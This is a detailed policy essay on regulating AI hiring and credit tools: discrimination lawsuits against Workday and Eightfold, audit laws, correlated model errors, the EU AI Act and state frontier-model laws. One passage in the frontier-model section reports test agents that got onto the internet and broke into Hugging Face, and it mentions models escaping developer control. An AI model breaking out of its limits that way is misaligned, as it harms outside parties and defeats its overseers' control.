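In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring, *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). By the end of September, the EEOC had told its staff to close pending complaints that rested only on disparate impact.

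On 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel went further and concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to hire by race to avoid lawsuits. Its main example is New Haven, Connecticut, where white firefighters did better than others on a promotion exam. The city risked a disparate-impact claim if it kept the results, so it discarded them because of the race of those who had passed. The Supreme Court ruled against the city in 2009.

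The opinion would limit liability to practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. An employer would need only a rational business purpose. Aptitude tests and similar requirements would count as job related unless they were arbitrary. The applicant would also have to prove more about what caused the disparity.

The worry about quotas is reasonable, since almost any selection method produces some difference between groups. But the narrower test would permit much of the discrimination that software can cause. A tool that favours people who resemble past employees has a plausible business purpose, even if nearly all the past employees were men. Applicants would have to find evidence of intent to discriminate in a system that the employer bought from another company.

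According to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, the opinion binds only the EEOC, so applicants can still sue. Crowell & Moring expects employers to use the opinion's arguments in court. Many states also have their own discrimination laws. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that 14 state attorneys general declared in September that disparate-impact claims remain enforceable. Colorado has passed a broader law on automated decisions.

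In October the EEOC sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the 1978 guidelines (Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). It had planned to complete the withdrawal in November and have it take effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. The withdrawal would not change how the other agencies interpret the guidelines, so the federal government could have two positions on the same hiring test.

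The EEOC also wants to stop collecting annual reports on the race and sex of employees from tens of thousands of companies, according to ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026). The reports cover employees, not applicants, so they could never show whether a screening tool was biased, but investigators could use them to decide which employers to look at first.

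### Mobley v. Workday: the vendor as agent

Workday sells software that employers use to receive and sort job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says that from 2018 he applied for 80 to 100 jobs through it and got none. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. According to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025), he complained to the EEOC in June 2021, and the agency dismissed the complaint in November 2022. He sued Workday three months later.

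Discrimination law mainly binds employers, and Mobley had not applied to work for Workday. His lawyers argued that Workday was covered as the employers' agent, because Title VII's definition of an employer includes its agents. The EEOC supported Mobley at the time. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin accepted the theory, reasoning that employers had allegedly delegated to Workday the traditional job of deciding who advances and who is rejected. A company that only supplies a spreadsheet would not be an agent, because the employer does the sorting. The judge rejected a separate argument that Workday was an employment agency.

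In May 2025 the judge let the age claim go forward on behalf of other applicants over 40. Workday had objected that its tools could affect applicants differently at each employer, since a tool might train itself on that employer's staff. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) explains that the judge instead treated the use of Workday's system to score and screen people as one common policy. Workday told the court that its system had handled about 1.1 billion rejected applications in the relevant period, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights. Separate lawsuits against individual employers could not cover that many applications.

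The ruling of 22 June 2026 extended the case to California's discrimination law. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) describes two of Workday's arguments. Workday argued that the state's law could not protect people who lived and applied for jobs elsewhere, but the judge replied that the plaintiffs had alleged conduct by Workday inside California, where it designs and runs the tools. Workday also argued that an agent is liable only if its customer is. The judge held that under California law a company like Workday is directly liable for its own part in hiring, so the plaintiffs do not have to prove that each employer broke the law.

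She also allowed a claim that the software picks up proxies for disability, such as time off for medical treatment. But she dismissed a claim of bias against Asian Americans, which the plaintiffs had added without permission.

Workday says the claims are false, that its tools look only at qualifications and do not make hiring decisions, and that it tests them rigorously. Nobody has yet proved otherwise, because these rulings decided only whether the allegations could amount to a violation. The public may not see the tests, because on 1 June the judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. On 6 July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately on whether federal age law allows applicants to bring disparate-impact claims, so the case continues with that question unsettled.

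If the plaintiffs win, Workday would have a strong reason to change its tools for every customer. The penalty against Capital One gave Amazon no comparable reason to change its cloud. But the agent theory probably does not extend beyond vendors like Workday. If a vendor builds its product on another company's foundation model, the model's developer can argue, like the supplier of the spreadsheet, that no employer delegated any hiring to it.

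### Kistler v. Eightfold: the score as a consumer report

Eightfold AI sells software that scores job applicants from zero to five on how well they fit a job. In January 2026 Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued the company in California, claiming that the score is a consumer report under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Their claim does not require proof of discrimination. If they are right, applicants would be entitled to a notice, a copy of the report before a rejection and a way to dispute mistakes.

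The complaint alleges that Eightfold collects social media profiles, location data and online activity, and attaches labels such as "team player" or "introvert", according to Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). The plaintiffs also rely on a 2024 circular in which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that hiring scores can be consumer reports. The bureau withdrew the circular in May 2025, so it now carries less weight.

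Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case in April. It argues that it makes software for employers' internal use, and that the Act does not apply to software that analyses what applicants provide (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). A spokesperson told Kulp that the company does not scrape social media and uses only data from candidates and customers (*Job seekers are suing an AI hiring tool*, 2026).

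The lawsuit against Eightfold may depend on where the data comes from. ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026) suggests that a court could treat the software as an internal tool if most of the data comes from the employer. The law firm adds that a computer-generated prediction is not automatically exempt from the Fair Credit Reporting Act, since courts have long applied the Act to reports that contain opinions. The plaintiffs' case is strongest if Eightfold combines an application with outside information and sells the result to many employers. A similar claim would be much weaker against a recruiter who pastes a CV into a foundation model and asks for a score.

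The case moved to federal court and was still at an early stage in late April. The court does not appear to have ruled on Eightfold's request since then, and Mills still described the theory as untested at the start of October.

Even a win might help applicants only a little. Pauline Kim, an employment law professor at Washington University, told Kulp that such an old law would bring some transparency but probably not enough to make the systems fair. The dispute process also works better for facts than for predictions, because an applicant can prove that a CV record has the wrong graduation date but can't easily prove that a score of 2.5 should have been 4.

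### Audits in New York City and Britain

New York City tried to make employers check their hiring tools for bias before anyone sued. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. They must also tell candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. The auditor compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, using the same kind of ratio as the 1978 guidelines. The law sets no passing score, and the audit doesn't have to cover age, the basis of the collective claim in Mobley.

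For the 2024 study *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, or under 5%, and notices to candidates from 13.

The 373 employers that published no audit were not necessarily breaking the law. The law covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool qualifies, so an outsider can't tell an employer that ignores the law from one with nothing to audit. Employers with poor results have a reason to decide that their tool doesn't qualify, since a published audit could help an applicant sue. The 18 published audits are therefore weak evidence about typical tools.

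Enforcement was weak too. The city's consumer agency relied largely on complaints and received only two in the first two years. It reviewed 32 companies and found one apparent violation, but state auditors found at least 17 at the same companies. Mills reports that the city has investigated proactively since January 2026 and issued its first fines, which can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, audited several providers of AI recruitment tools and reported its findings in November 2024. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and some guessed gender or ethnicity from a person's name. The regulator made almost 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted nearly all of them at least in part. Auditing one vendor can improve a tool for all of its customers, which New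 York can't do by checking employers one by one. But the audits were voluntary, and they looked mainly at data protection rather than at who got hired.

### Rejected by every employer

In hiring, a common-cause failure can mean that every employer rejects the same person because they all use a model that underrates that person. Researchers call this shared reliance on one model algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which a single disease can wipe out.

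Mobley's long run of rejections fits this description but can't prove it. A person with an independent 3% chance at each job would be rejected from 100 jobs in a row about 1 time in 20, and Workday has so many applicants that some would likely have such a run by chance.

In 2021 the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that monoculture can harm employers as well. Take two employers that each hire one person from the same three applicants, two good and one bad. They choose in random order. A human recruiter ranks the bad applicant first 20% of the time and second 30% of the time. An algorithm is better at the top of the list, and ranks the bad applicant first only 10% of the time but second 40% of the time. Each employer's chance of hiring the bad applicant is then:

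| | Rival uses its own recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Employer uses its own recruiter | 24% | 26% |
| Employer uses the algorithm | 17% | 25% |

Each of the two employers does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 25% chance of a bad hire, compared with 24% if both had kept their recruiters. The risk is higher because the employer that chooses second gets the next name on the same list, whereas a separate recruiter would assess the candidates independently. The difference is small here, and a sufficiently accurate algorithm would remove it.

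Real tools are rarely identical, so the harm to applicants depends on how closely the tools' mistakes match. Suppose two employers each wrongly reject a suitable applicant 30% of the time. The chance that both reject the same suitable applicant is p² + ρp(1 − p), where p is the error rate and ρ is the correlation between the two employers' errors. That chance is 9% if the errors are independent, 19.5% if the correlation is 0.5, and 30% if the errors are identical.

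### Do different models make the same mistakes?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues tested whether an employer could avoid monoculture by choosing a different developer's model. They compared more than 350 language models on two public leaderboards, and a smaller group on matching CVs to job descriptions. For multiple-choice questions, they measured how often each pair of models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

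On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Errors were also correlated on the CV task, and simulated hiring markets based on those results behaved broadly as the theory of monoculture predicts.

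Another 2025 paper, *Great Models Think Alike* by Shashwat Goel and colleagues, also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models improved. Its measure of similarity accounts for the agreement expected between two models simply because both are accurate.

These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and human test-takers cluster on them too, so random guessing is too low a baseline. Answer keys also contain mistakes. A 2024 review estimated that about 6.5% of the questions in one widely used exam had some kind of error. When the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer count as sharing a mistake. This affects accurate models most because they make few real errors.

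A hiring decision also differs from an exam because employers write different job descriptions, set their own cut-offs, and may still have a person read the applications. Employers could therefore reject different people despite using the same model, or the same people despite using different models. Nobody has published a measurement of how often either happens across real employers.

Monoculture also does not reduce the number of jobs. If every employer passes over one applicant, someone else gets the offer. Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg modelled a large job market in 2024 and found that under a shared algorithm more applicants get their first choice, because employers want the same people and those people can choose among offers. Sending out many applications also gives less of an advantage, which helps people who have little time to apply. But it also means that an applicant whom the algorithm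 underrates cannot improve their odds by applying to more employers.

Human recruiters are not a neutral alternative. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies and found that employers were 2.1 percentage points less likely to contact applicants with distinctively Black names. About a fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts lost to discrimination, so a Black applicant treated unfairly by one company could often do better at another. A model shared by many employers could discriminate less than the worst of these companies and still remove that second chance.

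When employers use the same vendor's tool, it can rank the same applicants low at all of them. An investigator who examines one employer at a time would miss this harm, just as a bank supervisor who examines lenders one at a time would miss it when they share a model. The vendor could count the applicants whom its tool ranked low everywhere, but US federal law does not require it to do so.

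## Rules on the model developer and the flow of information to sector regulators

Bank examiners, device reviewers and discrimination investigators seldom have any power over the company that trained a foundation model. The EU now has a body with that power, and some American states have placed narrower duties on model developers. These laws help a sector regulator only if what the developer knows about a fault reaches the regulator in time to act on it.

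### What the EU makes developers write down

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has a chapter on "general-purpose AI models", its name for foundation models. Since August 2025 the main provision, *Article 53* (reproduced by RGPD), has required developers to keep two sets of documents. One set describes how the developer trained and tested the model and how well it did in evaluations, and the developer must give it to the European Commission's AI Office or to national authorities on request. The other set is for firms that intend to build the model into their own products.

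The vendors who build on the model get the less informative set of documents. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 12* reproduces the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, the kinds of product it can go into, the rules on acceptable use, the release date and the type of data the developer used. Under the Act, the documents should also give vendors a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, but the list does not mention test results. The maker of a phone service for heart patients could therefore learn where the training data came from without learning how often the model misses an emergency. A hospital or recruiter that buys finished software has no right to either set.

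Developers of the most capable models have further duties. Under the Act's test, reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, a model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must test such a model for serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. An incident is serious if it has led to a death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A developer that finds a dangerous fault before it causes any of these harms does not have to report it under this rule.

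### What the AI Office can do

Under *Article 88* of the Act, only the Commission can enforce these duties. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can fine a developer for refusing to correct a problem as well as for withholding documents, whereas EU financial supervisors can fine a designated cloud provider only for refusing to cooperate.

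Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), officials examining a model can demand as much access as the developer's own employees have, including the source code and the model's weights (the numbers that training produces). They can also make the developer switch off its logs so that it can't watch the tests. If the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with the developer in the past year. That avoids a weakness of the American schemes for electrical products, encryption and cloud services, in which the supplier chooses and pays its own examiner. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings.

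In July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and changed how the AI Office and other authorities divide supervision. If a company builds a CV-screening tool on its own model, the AI Office supervises both. If an independent vendor builds the tool, the AI Office supervises the model and a national authority supervises the tool. Medical device authorities still supervise medical devices, even when one company makes both the model and the device, and financial supervisors still oversee the AI systems that banks provide.

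For the tools it supervises, the AI Office can also charge a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day until it corrects the problem. For a company with annual turnover of $100 billion, that is about $13.7 million a day, five times the maximum for a designated cloud provider with the same turnover.

The AI Act gives sector authorities several ways to get information about a model. An authority that can't finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model can ask the AI Office, which must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days. The authority can also ask the Commission to use its powers against the developer. Equality bodies can get documents through the national authority, which must request them from the company if necessary. But authorities may use what the AI Office collects about the tools it supervises only to enforce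 the AI Act, so a banking supervisor could not use it to judge whether a bank is sound.

### The delay to rules on high-risk uses

National authorities will rarely need this help for another year. The July law postponed the requirements for high-risk uses, which include credit scoring and hiring, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also postponed those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, by a year to 2 August 2028. The technical standards were late, so vendors could hardly have shown that they met them. Many of the national authorities that would enforce them were not ready on time either.

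The delay will still have effects after 2027 because, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems on the market before the deadline are exempt unless their makers modify them substantially. A vendor that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same design indefinitely. A vendor that replaces the tool's foundation model will have an incentive to argue that the design has not changed.

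One amendment may help regulators of hiring sooner. The law now lets developers and user firms, under strict safeguards, process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect bias in any AI system. Orrick points out that the law does not require anyone to check for bias.

### Colorado: rules that follow the decision

The EU regulates the model and the product separately, whereas the scope of Colorado's new law depends on the kind of decision being made about a person. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that materially influences decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care or government services. It will apply from 1 January 2027 and replaces a 2024 AI law that never took effect.

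A developer must tell user firms what its product is for, what kinds of data it trained on, and when they should not use it. It must also notify them "within a reasonable time" of updates likely to affect the results and of changes to the known limitations. In American medicine, by contrast, a model developer must announce an update only if a contract requires it.

The user firm must tell people beforehand that it uses such technology. If the decision goes against them, the firm must explain within 30 days what part the technology played, and they can ask for the product's name, version number and developer. They can correct false facts, but have no right to correct a score or prediction. They can also ask for a human to review the decision, where that is commercially reasonable. The version number may be the most useful of these details, because an outsider could use it to notice that complaints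 against a lender and a recruiter involve the same software.

General-purpose developers can avoid most of these rules. The law covers component suppliers only if they market, configure or contract for the component to be used in such decisions, and it excludes chatbots whose terms forbid that use. As with medical devices, the developer's stated purpose largely determines whether the rules apply. The notices go to user firms, so it is unclear what a component supplier owes the vendor between it and the user firm.

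Health care is mostly outside the law as well. The text exempts organisations covered by the federal health privacy law from most duties, except in decisions about jobs, although Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) describes the law as extending to healthcare organisations. The law also exempts devices that the FDA oversees. Banks, however, lost the exemption they had under the 2024 law. A lender may rely on its federal notice of refusal if that notice also meets Colorado's requirements.

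No regulator receives any of these documents automatically. The 2024 law would have required developers to tell the state attorney general about any discrimination they discovered, but Goodwin notes that the new law dropped this duty. Only the attorney general can enforce the new law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give companies 60 days to fix a problem before taking action. For the 2026–27 budget year, the legislature provided $46,190 and assumed that enforcement would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee.

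The liability rule may have more effect. If an applicant wins a discrimination case under existing state law, the court must divide fault between the developer and the user firm, and neither can pass its share to the other by contract. Goodwin expects this to encourage both to test their systems even though the law no longer requires it.

Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May that a lawsuit could still delay the replacement law (*Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026). Elon Musk's company xAI had sued over the 2024 law in April, and the federal government moved to join the case, its first intervention against a state AI law (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, 2026).

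### State laws on frontier models

California and New York have taken a third approach, which is to regulate developers of the most advanced models, often called frontier models. California's law, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York's law requires these reports within 72 hours and gives oversight to the Department of Financial Services. Both laws focus on catastrophes, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control.

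*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) explains why regulators want reports from inside the laboratories. Developers often run their most advanced models internally before release, sometimes with fewer safeguards. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of a group of AI agents with the usual safeguards off. The agents found a way to communicate, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

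Narayan proposes that New York share such confidential reports with other states through a platform that financial regulators already use. This suits New York because state financial departments have shared licensing records on a common system for years. Other states would not have to demand the same reports separately, and reports describing dangerous capabilities would go through a secure channel that already works. But the officials on that system supervise lenders and money transmitters, so reports might never reach those who oversee hospitals or employers. The reports would also contain little about ordinary errors.

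### One fault, three users

Suppose Company A releases a new version of its model that sometimes drops the decimal point when reading scanned documents, so that 2.5 becomes 25. Three vendors have built products on the model. A bank's loan tool reads an applicant's mortgage rate as 25% and recommends a refusal. A recruiter's tool reads a candidate's experience as 25 years and ranks that person above better candidates. A hospital's dosing tool proposes 25 mg of a drug instead of 2.5 mg, a nurse approves it, and the patient is seriously harmed. Company A then finds the fault. Its model is large enough that the EU's extra duties apply.

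| Who needs to know | EU | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three vendors | Company A must keep its documents for them up to date (AI Act, Article 53). Gap: no deadline | Gap: only if a contract requires it | Gap: only if a contract requires it |
| Bank and recruiter | Gap until December 2027, when vendors must tell them about corrections (AI Act, Article 20) | In Colorado from January, the vendors must tell them. Gap elsewhere | Gap: only if a contract requires it |
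| An authority responsible for AI | Company A must tell the AI Office, because a patient was seriously harmed (AI Act, Article 55) | Gap: state frontier laws cover catastrophic risks | Gap: no such authority |
| Device regulator | The device's maker must report within 15 days (device law) | The device's maker must report, usually within 30 days (FDA rules) | The device's maker must report within 15 days (device law) |
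| Bank supervisor | Gap. From December 2027 the vendor must report, but only if the refusals breach fundamental rights (AI Act, Article 73) | Gap: the duty on suppliers to warn banks covers disruption of service | The bank must report what its regulators would reasonably expect to know (FCA principles) |
| Equality or employment regulator | Gap. From December 2027, through a national authority, on the same condition | Gap | Gap |

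In all three places, a regulator learns of the harm to the patient because device law already required a report. But the report comes from the device's maker, who may not know that the model caused the error. Regulators in the United States would receive no report about the wrongly refused borrower or the overlooked job applicants. Regulators in the EU probably wouldn't either, because a misread number is a mistake rather than a breach of fundamental rights.

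The EU's future rule also depends on the vendor knowing about the fault. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, the vendor, as the provider of a high-risk system, must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or 10 if someone has died. If Company A says nothing, the vendor's 15 days may not begin for months. The rule also forbids the vendor to alter the system in a way that could hide the cause until it has told the authorities. This restriction does not bind Company A, which could withdraw the faulty version immediately. Doing so would protect other patients, but investigators would need Company A to keep a copy.

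From December 2027, vendors and their suppliers must agree in writing what information the supplier will provide, and the July law makes failure to do so punishable by a fine. This will give vendors more leverage and help small ones that could not have negotiated such a clause alone.

The Commission will also be well placed to notice when incidents share a source, because national authorities must pass on every serious incident that companies report under the AI Act. It would not learn of the overdose this way, since the Act leaves injuries from medical devices to device law. Latvijas Banka, the Latvian central bank, reports that the Commission has drafted a reporting template for high-risk systems, separate from the one for models with systemic risk. Unless both forms identify the model the same way, officials could have reports from a vendor and Company A on the same fault and not connect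 them.

### Who should oversee the developer?

Britain leaves AI mainly to its existing regulators. The best reason for this is that they can judge a wrong answer by its consequences, which a general AI authority would have to learn sector by sector. They can also act under existing laws without first defining AI. But in the example above, none of them could make Company A warn anybody. The government's AI Security Institute tests leading models, but it depends on developers' cooperation. Howse (2026), in *Gates's call for AI coordination tests UK's sector-led model*, reports that Bill Gates has called for national bodies to set AI priorities across government, because individual regulators may overlook risks that span sectors. The criticism is fair, but a body that only set priorities could not make Company A warn anybody either.

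In the United States, Congress could create a federal regulator with power over developers, perhaps including approval of models before release. Such a regulator could demand the facts from Company A, which no federal agency can reliably do now. But an agency built to find dangerous capabilities might not look for dropped decimal points, and might not tell a bank examiner if it found one. Requiring approval before release could also delay repairs, as certification does for encryption products, which change much less often than models.

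The Trump administration considered a lighter version in July. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) describes a plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop, for an independent body under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It would be modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the brokerage industry funds and which oversees brokers on the SEC's behalf. Developers wanted more predictable oversight after US export controls led Anthropic to switch off two of its models temporarily in June. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a similar plan, which the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised.

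An industry-funded body could pay for experts and computing power that a government agency would struggle to afford, and it could revise its tests faster than Congress revises a law. But developers would be paying their own examiner. FINRA has the same weakness, and the SEC oversees it. The administration had not decided who would fund the AI body, what it would test or what role the SEC would have, and the president had not reviewed the plan. Hassabis's version focuses on threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, so it too would probably miss the faulty loan decisions.

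Coglianese and Crum focus more on the kind of rule a regulator applies than on which body regulates. They argue that regulators can't write detailed design rules for a tool with countless uses. Performance standards work when a regulator can name and measure the problem in advance, so they suit a single-purpose product better than a general model. Companies can game published test scores, and few consumers understand them. Liability applies after the harm has occurred, and a victim may be unable to show whether the developer, the vendor or the user firm caused it.

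They favour management-based regulation, in which the law makes a developer write a plan for finding and controlling risks, follow it, record the results and keep revising it. Developers would have to tell their users about known problems and take in reports from them, and government or private auditors would check that they did. The rule would require Company A to have a working procedure for warning its three vendors. That procedure would cover both a dropped decimal point and a biological threat, without anyone having to predict the fault. EU law already does this in part, since it requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce the risks themselves.

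A company can also neglect an excellent plan, or write one that it could not carry out, as some banks may have done with their exit plans for cloud providers. Coglianese and Crum accept that companies' efforts may slacken unless regulators pay close attention, and that such attention takes money and skilled staff. The AI Office has the advantage that it can test the model as well as read the plan. The July law urges the Commission to give the office enough permanent technical experts, but leaves the funding to the EU's ordinary budget process.
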